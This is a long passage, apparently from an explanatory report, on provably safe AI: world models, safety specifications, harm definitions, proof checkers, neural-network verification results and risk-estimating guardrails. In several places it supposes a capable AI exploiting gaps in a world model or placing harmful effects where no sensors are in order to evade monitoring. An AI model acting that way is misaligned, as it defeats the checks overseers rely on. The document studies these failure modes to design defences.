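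The language should allow infinitely many states and even infinitely many dimensions, as when a state includes the temperature at every point along a cable. The state space only has to be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact sets cover it, as the intervals from −n to n cover the number line. The language also has to handle both known probabilities and imprecise ones, such as a range for how often a power line fails.

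ARIA's researchers rely on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. Circuits, computer programs and many scientific models can be drawn as diagrams of parts joined by rules, so one theory of diagrams might cover them all. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of the SQL databases that most organisations still use.

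Davidad said that the theory would appear in September 2026 as a thesis of several hundred pages, and that some useful tools should follow by the end of 2027. It is unclear whether the thesis came out on time. When he gave the interview, the work on world models was still almost entirely theoretical.

### Grades of specification

The specification states which of the model's possible futures are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these too:

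| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks decide what some human concepts refer to |
| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
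| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties that are hard to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in every situation |

Engineers routinely use level 3, for example to keep a drone inside a permitted area. Davidad's plans, which aim only to rule out catastrophes, don't need level 7.

A specification must be possible to satisfy completely, which usually isn't true of the reward that developers give an AI in training. An AI rewarded for reducing blackouts always has a reason to reduce them further, perhaps by strange methods. If the specification instead requires the risk of a blackout to be at most one in a million, a controller that achieves this gains nothing by lowering the risk further, which weakens the pressure behind Goodhart's law.

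Rules can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. It is hard to specify correct behaviour for a car's camera software because nobody can define exactly, in mathematics, which patterns of light count as a pedestrian. It is much easier to specify that the car must not hit anything.

### A limit compared with doing nothing

Ammann's thesis mentions one useful form of specification, an upper limit on how much an AI's output may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a new grid controller, it could read: "In every model we consider possible, installing this controller raises the probability of a major blackout in the next 24 hours by at most one in a million." In symbols,

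P_m(H | π) − P_m(H | ∅) ≤ δ for every m in M.

H is a major blackout, π is the new controller, ∅ means leaving the old controller in place, M is the set of models and δ is one in a million.

Suppose M contains a calm model and a stormy one, with these invented chances of a blackout per million days:

| Model | Old controller | New controller | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
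| Stormy | 400 | 400.5 | 0.5 |

The new controller passes. If the specification had required the total risk to be below one in a million, neither controller would have passed in either model, and the grid would have kept the old one anyway. The proof has to compare the two controllers within the same model, because subtracting the old controller's calm figure from the new one's stormy figure would give an increase of 398.5, mostly due to the weather.

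The result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means keeping an old controller that is about to break down, the new one could be almost as bad and still pass. If it means having no controller at all, nearly anything passes. The comparison also hides changes in who suffers. A controller that prevents a blackout in one city and causes an equally likely one in another adds no net risk, but people in the second city could reasonably say that it harmed them.

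### Formal definitions of harm

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have defined harm in terms of causes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, give a short version of the definition. It uses a causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how each depends on others. The equations can be used to work out what would have changed if a variable had a different value. The model gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and it includes a default utility for what is normal or expected in the situation.

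An event causes harm if:

- the actual outcome is worse than the default, and
- some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI chooses a treatment that leaves a patient with an outcome worth 0.6. Another treatment would have given 0.9, and no treatment 0.3. The AI harmed the patient if the default is competent care, worth 0.8, but not if the default is no treatment. The definition makes disagreements about harm precise, but people still have to settle them by choosing the default.

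The short version also has trouble when either of two causes would have been enough. If two faulty controllers would each have caused the same blackout alone, fixing only one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause. Halpern's full definition of causation is more complicated, partly to deal with such cases.

To assess harm in this sense, a world model must do more than predict outcomes. For example, 10% of patients might lose their hearing with a drug, and 10% without it. If they are the same patients, the drug harms nobody. But the drug might instead save the hearing of one group and destroy that of another, in which case it harms 10% of patients. Any clinical trial would be expected to give the same result either way, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. A cautious proof would therefore have to allow for harm to the full 10%, even though hearing loss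 is no more common with the drug than without it.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Boundaries between agents

Another way to avoid writing down everything people value is to protect the boundaries between people. A cell's membrane, a person's skin and a computer's login screen are all boundaries. Many of the worst harms, including stabbing, infection and theft, involve something crossing a boundary in an abnormal way. Davidad hoped that a few warning signs could rule out an existential catastrophe, largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant towards a mathematical account of boundaries.

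Critch's account uses information. Let V be the state of whatever is inside, B the boundary and E the environment. In a simplified form, the leakage through the boundary between one moment and the next is

I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Bₜ).

Leakage is how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction of what happens inside a boundary, for someone who already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary. It is zero when the environment affects the inside only through the boundary, and large when, for example, a bullet enters someone's body. A specification could limit how much an AI's output increases leakage into each person.

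Boundaries are attractive because the AI doesn't need to know what each person wants. But surgery breaches the skin and most patients welcome it, so the specification would also need a definition of consent. Some harms, such as buying up a town's entire food supply, don't breach anyone's skin. Manipulation is particularly hard to define as a breach because a persuasive lie enters through the eyes and ears, as honest advice does. Boundaries may therefore be more useful for ruling out some kinds of violence than as a complete account of safety.

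### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Mathematics can't determine whether δ should be one in a million or one in a billion. Dalrymple and colleagues think the figure should ideally come from collective deliberation. Other industries use a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, with lower limits for larger accidents.

Somebody also has to divide the total acceptable risk among the operators. If 1,000 grids each accept a one-in-a-million daily risk of a blackout, each operator might consider its own risk negligible, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is about 31%.

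In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark suggested making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, as American law already does for medicines. That would presumably give regulators the final say. ARIA has been looking for ways to let groups with different attitudes to risk deliberate and bargain, including when their preferences are only partly known. However, a group can agree on a numerical bound without understanding the model that gives it meaning.

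### Can anyone model biology and human behaviour?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that advocates of these methods had badly underestimated how hard modelling is. He compared their hopes with what engineers can prove today. NASA's engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

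Biology is much harder. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Getting the starting data would also be a problem. Mapping one millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

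A reader replied that Dickson was attacking something nobody had proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list without simulating anybody's body. This reply works for pathogens on the list. But their paper also describes an AI that keeps the risk of harmful applications below a set bound for any sequence, and Dickson's objection to that seems right, because a list can't include a virus that an AI has just invented.

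Sometimes a different model avoids the biology. Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that an air gap can stop infection by keeping particles from travelling from the place where someone makes them to the people who would breathe them. A proof could then be about air pressure and filters. It would work for viruses nobody had thought of, but the air gap would protect only the people inside the building.

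Modelling human behaviour involves a similar choice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and understandable model of people may be impossible, so they would have the proof cover a whole set of behaviours. Suppose a million homes can each draw between 0 and 10 kilowatts. If the model allows any combination, the controller must be ready for demand to jump instantly by 10 gigawatts. That might be several times larger than any jump that has ever happened, and there may be no affordable controller that can be proved safe against it. If the engineers rule out such jumps, they are assuming something about human behaviour that an AI or a foreign government could make false by switching on a million heaters at once.

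They also argue that an AI needs a predictable world to carry out a complicated plan reliably, so any AI capable enough to be a serious danger shows that accurate models are possible. This doesn't show that people could understand such a model. An attacker also needs to predict the result of only one plan, whereas the proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. They also reply that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, but stating assumptions explicitly doesn't make them more likely to be true.

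Dickson's claim that advocates mostly promise a failure rate of zero is weaker, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI explicitly allows upper bounds on probability. But Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, also complained in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers substantially over-claim.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models, and thought major help with models would probably require superintelligence. Ammann's thesis cites newer evidence from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Writing a large world model may soon be quick, but checking its accuracy will still require measurements of real grids and patients, which AI can't speed up nearly as much.

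Even an accurate model may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson pointed out that a customer with a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to the last transistor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check at all. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspections. Ammann also lists this as an unsolved problem, and says supply-chain security and confidential computing might help.

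### Words without clean definitions

Suppose a specification forbids an AI from murdering a human. People disagree about whether an embryo is a human, and about whether a patient whose brain has stopped working is still alive. Future technology may add other cases, such as a detailed computer copy of a person's brain. Defining "murder" also requires an account of intention and of which killings are lawful. Courts can use such vague terms because a judge can decide a hard case after it happens, but a proof requires the answer in advance for every case the AI might bring about.

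One reply is to use several definitions and require the AI to satisfy all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow sets of specifications for a similar reason. If people disagree about when death occurs, the AI must avoid causing death by any of the definitions. This works when only one kind of error is dangerous. It doesn't work for a system that allocates organs for transplant, because another patient dies if the system treats a donor as alive for too long.

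Level 4 specifications use a neural network to classify what counts as a human. The network may classify nearly every photograph as people would and still be wrong about some unusual arrangement of matter. An AI that searches for plans satisfying the specification may find one that harms people whom the network fails to classify as human. A safety proof that relied on the network would still be formally correct.

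A specification can often avoid words that are hard to define. A grid operator can specify voltage and frequency without defining a human, and a mask designer can specify the fraction of particles that the material must stop. Davidad estimates that tasks producing between 5% and 12% of GDP could have a specification precise enough to leave only one right answer. He considers that a lot, but it leaves out most of the economy. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice could not have a specification that precise, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do next.

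AI may help people find the hard cases by criticising a proposed definition, or by producing examples that fit one definition but not another, before anyone relies on either. Settling these cases is harder than finding them, because some disagreements about what counts as a human have lasted for centuries and more examples are unlikely to end them.

### What a superhuman AI could find in the gaps

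Any world model omits things, and a capable AI might look for them. If the model leaves out radio waves, a specification that limits blackouts doesn't stop a controller from using the grid's cables as a radio transmitter. The same problem arises even in computing, where everything follows exact rules. Programmers can prove that their own program resists certain attacks, but to prove that it can't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, they would need a model of that server that includes the bug.

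A conservative model can cover some omissions without naming them. Engineers add an unknown disturbance d to the equation for how the system changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, where |d| ≤ D.

Here x is the state of the grid, u is what the controller does, and d is any other influence up to size D. If a proof works for every d, it covers any forgotten influence no larger than D, whatever its cause. With D at 500 megawatts, the same proof covers a broken turbine, a sudden cloud and a cyberattack on water heaters. But the method covers only influences on quantities already in the model. If x doesn't include fumes from the batteries, the proof doesn't cover harm to the people who breathe them, however large D is.

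Monitoring covers other gaps, but it is more reliable against accidents than against an adversary, which could choose a controller whose harmful effects appear only where there are no sensors. Narrowing the task helps more, because an AI that can affect the world only by designing a battery controller has far fewer omissions to exploit than one that runs an economy. For the narrowest tasks, such as the sorting program, the computer may be the only thing left to exploit.

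## Producing and checking the proofs

Once people have agreed on a world model and a safety specification, they need to find and check a proof that the AI's output meets the specification. Davidad's design gives the search to an untrusted AI. This is reasonable only because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one.

To find out whether 1,022,117 is prime, someone who tries the primes in order needs 169 divisions to discover that 1,009 divides it. But anyone given the numbers 1,009 and 1,013 can multiply them and see that 1,022,117 is not prime. The pair is a certificate, and checking it doesn't require trusting whoever supplied it.

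A formal proof works the same way at greater length. Each line is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. A checker goes through the lines in order, so checking time grows roughly with the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder because it involves choices. With ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and perhaps only a few reach the conclusion. Checking can still be slow when a true statement has no short proof, which is a serious problem for proofs about neural networks.

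### What a trusted kernel does

People usually write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that fills in routine steps and rejects invalid ones. The search tools in these programs are large and may contain bugs, so the designers keep the rules of logic in a small, separate part called the kernel. As *Isabelle/HOL* explains, only the kernel can create a theorem. If a faulty search tool or a hostile AI proposes an invalid step, the kernel rejects it.

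Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough to read very carefully. In *The State of Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out that users can export Lean's proofs and check them independently, and other programmers have written their own proof checkers, called kernels, to do this. Checking a proof with several kernels makes it less likely that a bug in one will let a false proof through, unless the others share the bug.

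Even with a perfect kernel, people still have to trust several other things:

- the axioms and the assumptions about the world
- the statement of the theorem, including every definition it uses
- the translation of the real system into the language of the proof
- the computer that runs the checker
- the claim that the system in use is the one in the proof.

Bad assumptions can be hard to notice because they make proofs easier. Suppose one team's part of a grid model fixes the frequency at exactly 50 hertz, while another team's part has it drop when a power station fails. The two parts contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. The AI could then produce a valid proof that there will never be a blackout, and the kernel would accept it. A useful precaution is to ask the AI to prove something absurd from the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the model needs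 repair, though failure doesn't show that the model is consistent.

### A certificate worked through

A certificate can be a single formula, even when the claim covers an unlimited period. For example, a machine might have a fault level between 0 and 10. At each step the level rises by 1 with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 with probability 2/3. At level 0 the machine shuts down safely, and at level 10 it fails. It starts at level 1, and its operators want an upper bound on the probability that it ever fails.

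An AI proposes the function

V(x) = 2^(x−10),

where x is the fault level. A checker then has to confirm three facts:

1. V is never negative.
2. V equals 1 at level 10.
3. From every level between 1 and 9, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The third takes one line of arithmetic, because V doubles when the level rises and halves when it falls:

⅓ × 2V(x) + ⅔ × ½V(x) = V(x).

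The average value of V can't grow, so it never exceeds its starting value, V(1) = 2⁻⁹ = 1/512. V is 1 for every failed machine and at least zero for every other machine, so the probability of failure is at most 1/512, or about 0.002. The exact probability is 1/1023, about half this limit.

Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. ARIA funds a project by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for specifications about the order and timing of events. These specifications are more complicated than "never reach level 10".

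Now suppose that the engineers measured badly and the level really rises with probability 0.4. The probability of failure is then about 0.009, more than four times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee fails even though the proof is valid, because the proof relies on the engineers' incorrect measurement.

To guard against this, the engineers could ask for a certificate that holds for every probability of rising from 0.3 to 0.4. The function 1.5^(x−10) passes the checks throughout that range. Here are the resulting limits:

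| Assumed chance of rising | Certificate | Guaranteed limit | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/3 | 2^(x−10) | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| From 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5^(x−10) | 0.026 | 0.0003 to 0.0088 |
| From 0.3 to 0.4 | (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) | 0.0088 | 0.0003 to 0.0088 |

The simple cautious certificate raises the limit thirteenfold, but much of the increase comes from a loose choice of formula. The last function in the table passes the same checks and lowers the limit to 0.0088. No certificate for this range can give a lower limit, because the risk is that high at one end of the range.

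The rest comes from caution. If the true probability that the level rises is 1/3, the lowest risk the engineers can guarantee is nine times the true risk. Under a specification that allowed a risk of 0.005, the gatekeeper would block a machine that was safe enough. The engineers could redesign the machine or collect more data. If they could rule out any probability above 0.35, the best limit would fall to about 0.0018. Ruling those probabilities out with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,000 recorded steps, if the true probability is 1/3 and stays the same.

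The limit holds even if an adversary chooses a new probability between 0.3 and 0.4 at every step, so the cautious certificates don't themselves require the probability to stay the same.

### Grades of verifier

A proof is only one way of supporting a safety claim. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they would provide:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
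| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details, for wider coverage |
| 4 | An automatic tool that uses the system's responses to choose new inputs that might fool it |
| 5 | A similar tool that also examines the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
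| 7 | Sampling with the same property that starts where trouble seems most likely |
| 8 | Sampling with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | A level 9 guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. The fault-level certificate reaches level 10 because a person can check it by hand. For formal proofs, they think level 9 is enough, because people can examine the small checker instead of reading an enormous proof.

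Level 8 seems much weaker than level 9 against a capable adversary. If sampling has covered 99.9% of a system's possible inputs, the remaining 0.1% may contain all the dangerous ones, and an attacker would search there.

### How programs verify neural networks

Neural networks are difficult to verify because each one contains many small switches. A common kind of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two such neurons:

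y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose someone wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method finds limits for each neuron separately. Each outputs at most 1, so this method shows only that y is at most 2. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and when x is negative, the first does. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

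The best current tools combine quickly computed limits with splitting, and run many of the calculations in parallel on graphics processors. With 300 neurons there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid nearly all of them by finding limits that settle many cases at once, but this isn't guaranteed to work for a given network.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven tools on problems such as these:

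| Network's task | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice meets given rules throughout a range of five measurements |
| Predict power flows on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
| Classify small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
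| Classify larger images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all of the input's pixel values |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the claim in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in 1,082. NNV settled the fewest problems, 1,101.

These figures don't measure a general success rate. The organisers score each tool relative to the best one on each set of problems, so α,β-CROWN's score of 1,567 out of a possible 1,600 doesn't mean it solved 98% of the problems. The people who supply the problems also select them for difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could already verify and images for which an ordinary attack found a counterexample. The transformers were also unusually small and classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

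Many of the claims are modest. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A proof that the robot still gives a chair the same label after this movement doesn't cover what happens if the robot takes a step. More generally, a proof about an image classifier covers small changes to one chosen image and doesn't extend to other images.

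The competition also included text classifiers. A language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network of about 4,000 parameters sorted those lists into two classes. The tools verified only this second network, not the language model. For each sentence, the researchers generated rephrasings and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. A successful proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover a new rephrasing whose list falls outside it.

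### Mistakes by the verifiers

Verifiers can be wrong too. Kaulen and colleagues found 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA in the competition's main track. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its designer acknowledges that its positive verdicts are not sound proofs. The scoring rules can still reward such verdicts. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess raises a tool's expected score whenever it is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

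Rounding caused a further problem, because computers store most numbers only approximately and different chips may round slightly differently. The organisers found cases in which an input violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one in a million for counterexamples, the number of incorrect or incomplete results rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA and 17 for NeuralSAT. NNV had 19 and PyRAT had 2, up from none under the stricter rule. The verifier α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

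An error of one in a million between ideal arithmetic and a real chip's arithmetic could matter if an AI chose a controller because the controller exploited that error, though it would hardly matter for a picture of a cat. A proof for such a controller needs to describe the chip's arithmetic or leave a margin large enough to cover the error.

More seriously, most of these verifiers are large programs without a small trusted kernel. Researchers have begun to make them produce proofs that a simpler program can check, and Kaulen and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually. In the meantime, the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples, and any tool that claims to have proved one of these must have a bug. VNN-COMP's *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, again with standardised benchmarks.

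### Learned certificates for controllers

A proof about a controller has to cover the whole feedback loop, not just the response to one image, because each decision affects the next situation the controller faces. The fault-level machine had only nine levels to check, whereas a drone can have infinitely many positions and speeds.

In such cases, engineers can train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Ammann's thesis for Safeguarded AI gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A Lyapunov function resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller always makes the value fall until the system reaches its resting point, the system can't wander away. The process goes as follows:

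1. An AI trains the controller and a candidate certificate.
2. A verifier looks for a state where the certificate breaks its own rules, for example where the value rises instead of falling.
3. If the verifier finds one, the AI adds it to the training data and tries again.
4. If the verifier proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

The verified systems are small. One group of problems in the 2025 competition covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools must prove that the certificate respects the safety limits and that the system, once inside the safe region, never leaves it. These claims cover every permitted state, unlike the claims about individual images.

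Another group concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its networks have only 275 parameters and six inputs. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. A proof of stability therefore applies only to the approximation. Somebody still has to show that the approximation is close enough to the drone.

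Size limits verification more here than it does for image classifiers. A verifier that divided each of six state variables into 100 intervals would have 10¹² cells to check, and each further variable would multiply that by 100. Well-chosen bounds can cover many cells at once, but a national grid has thousands of variables. The field is also still small. In a 2026 competition for control systems with neural components, four tools competed on 12 benchmark problems.

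The power-flow networks are larger, with up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, and come closer to a grid operator's needs. They predict how much each generator should produce, and the tools check whether the prediction could violate limits such as those on voltage. But the claim covers only a single prediction under small changes in demand, not what a controller would do to the grid over a day. The researchers also acknowledge that their changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

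### Software proofs with AI help

Verified software had an impressive record before AI could help with it. Ammann's thesis describes an American defence programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by a team of testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, the small central part of an operating system. The main obstacle was labour, because the effort of proving software correct has historically risen steeply with its size.

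AI has reduced that obstacle quickly. Harmonic's system Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. Logical Intelligence reports that its system Aleph solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of formal problems from a university mathematics competition. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so no one has to trust the systems that wrote them.

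Software, unlike competition problems, usually doesn't come with a precise statement of what to prove. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave general-purpose language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a lot of automatic proof search, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Newer models would probably do better.

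Larger projects show more clearly what work remains for people. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) described how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. The borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. In the 39,000-line development, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 repaired broken proofs, applied known patterns in new places and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply insight for new kinds of proof.

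An AI also converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved results about it. The obvious specification for such software is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification, so checking that the software makes files smaller requires another theorem or an ordinary test.

For code in other languages, people also have to trust a translation. Several tools convert programs in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, into a form that a proof assistant can handle. Google's zerocopy team is building a system called Anneal for the parts of Rust programs where the usual protections are switched off. These parts account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to Lean. Developers write the specification in comments beside the code. In a demonstration,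 an AI agent wrote code of this kind and proved it sound. When an operation is too opaque to verify, the developer can state what it does as an axiom. This is practical, but a false axiom would undermine every proof that relies on it.

Translating a program from one language to another is an attractive task because the old program can serve as the specification, so nobody has to describe its purpose in mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking an AI to convert code from C to Rust and prove that the two versions behave alike. The new version will also reproduce the old one's mistakes, so they would require it to be free of certain classes of security flaw.

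Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This may be true of a cryptographic library, where the mathematics already defines the right answer. ARIA is testing how far the claim holds elsewhere, with £22 million for eight projects on production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents.

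Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that a specialist AI could search for the proofs. It would read only mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add facts to a formal library, so it would learn little about people or how to influence them. In practice, a general-purpose model did the routine work on Move. The kernel rejects such a model's false proofs, but the added safeguard of an AI that knows little about people is missing.

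### Kolm

A person can keep track of a few thousand lines of proof. Many AI agents working together could produce far more, with each relying on what the others have proved. Safeguarded AI is developing a tool for this called Kolm. Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that Kolm is both a proof assistant and a decentralised database, and that it checks proofs step by step while many contributors build them. He expects the largest gains to come from huge numbers of AIs working in parallel, which makes coordination important.

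Ammann's thesis sets out requirements for the programme's proof infrastructure. An agent should be able to make a database change conditional on a proof, so that every stored theorem has passed the checker. Adding a fact shouldn't require rechecking everything. Each agent should work on its own copy of the database, with the copies merged later.

Suppose one agent lowers the assumed rating of a grid's batteries while another proves that the grid can survive a storm. An ordinary version-control system might merge their work without flagging a conflict if the changes are in different files. The kind of database Ammann describes would identify the violated constraint, and the agents would have to repair the proof before merging.

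Kolm was at a very early stage when davidad gave the interview, and there is no public evidence yet that it can handle large proofs. The plan is to make it usable from within Lean and to let it import theorems that Lean has checked. This would save a lot of work, but a bug in Lean's kernel could then put a false theorem into Kolm. People in the programme would also have to audit specifications as fast as agents produce them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and part of the programme aims to help people inspect them.

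### Proofs built from interpretability

The verifiers in the competition don't use any information about how a network works. They calculate bounds and split the problem into cases, which becomes infeasible when a network has too many inputs. Researchers who understood how the network works might be able to write a much shorter proof.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks to return the largest number in a short list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. A computer can try them all, and the record of the results is a proof of how often the network is right. But with ten numbers there would be more than 10¹⁸ lists.

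The researchers found that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof based on this can establish that attention favours larger numbers by some minimum amount, and that the copying step then produces the right answer despite interference from the other numbers up to some maximum. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and they call it compact because it takes far less computation than trying every list.

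Researchers tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, but a more faithful understanding of the network tightened the guarantee for a given proof length. This suggests a way to test interpretability explanations, because one that leaves out something important should lead to a loose guarantee, however plausible it sounds.

The method has trouble with the parts of a network that have no obvious structure. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small errors, each of size 0.01 and either positive or negative. If their signs are random, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues identified this as a central obstacle. Their networks were also tiny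 and performed a task with an exact definition, so the work is a long way from a proof that a language model won't deceive people.

Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues built MIPS, a system that trains a small network on a task, converts the network's internal states into a finite list of steps and searches for a short Python program that does the same thing. It solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing code directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

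Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a possible route to verified systems, because programmers know much more about verifying code than about verifying networks. Nobody has to prove that the program matches the original network, because a program that meets the specification can replace it. But this works only if a reasonably short program can do the task. There may be no such program for recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter, and a translation with billions of arbitrary-looking numbers would be as hard to verify as the network.

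Language models have also become much better at writing programs since 2024, so extracting simple programs from networks is less useful. Extraction would be more useful if networks learned valuable algorithms that neither people nor language models could find directly.

### Proving the output or proving the AI

Almost all the successes described here concern things that an AI made, not the AI itself. For example, Claude helped to prove facts about Move's borrow checker. Safeguarded AI also verifies only the outputs that leave the AI's container.

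An AI's outputs are easier to verify than the AI itself. A program or small controller can be much simpler than the AI that designed it. If the proof is too difficult, people can ask for a different design that is easier to prove correct, as engineers do when they avoid clever code in aircraft. The output also stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas each round of training changes the AI and may invalidate a proof about it.

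A proof about the AI itself would be more valuable, since it could cover everything the AI does. For a large language model, this would require proofs about networks thousands of times larger than the biggest in the 2025 competition. More computing power might help with size, but the proof would also need a mathematical definition of the property being proved. That is easy to write for "the label doesn't change when the pixels change slightly", but nobody has a comparable definition of "the model doesn't try to mislead people".

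The distinction becomes less helpful when the output is another agent. Suppose a company asks a contained AI for a system to negotiate with suppliers. The AI could return a large neural network, which is an artefact but is no easier to verify than the AI that made it. The company could restrict the negotiator to offers below a fixed price and prove that the restriction holds. That would protect the company's budget but wouldn't stop the negotiator from lying to the suppliers.

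## Estimating the chance of harm where proof is out of reach

Nobody can prove that an AI negotiator will never mislead a supplier, but someone might estimate how likely each of its messages is to do so, or how often it will happen in a year. Two research programmes are trying to develop mathematical methods for making such estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, wants a separate AI to assess the risk of each action before an agent takes it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a network's internal structure to calculate how often it will fail.

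### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bayesian guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory implies some probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail combines these probabilities into one and blocks the action if the result is above a threshold. The guardrail learns about harm from data, so nobody has to define harm formally, but the paper leaves collecting that data to future work.

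The obvious way to combine the theories is to average them. Suppose an AI proposes a laboratory experiment and two theories remain. The first has a weight of 0.95 and implies a 0.001 chance of harm. The second has a weight of 0.05 and implies a 0.4 chance. The average is

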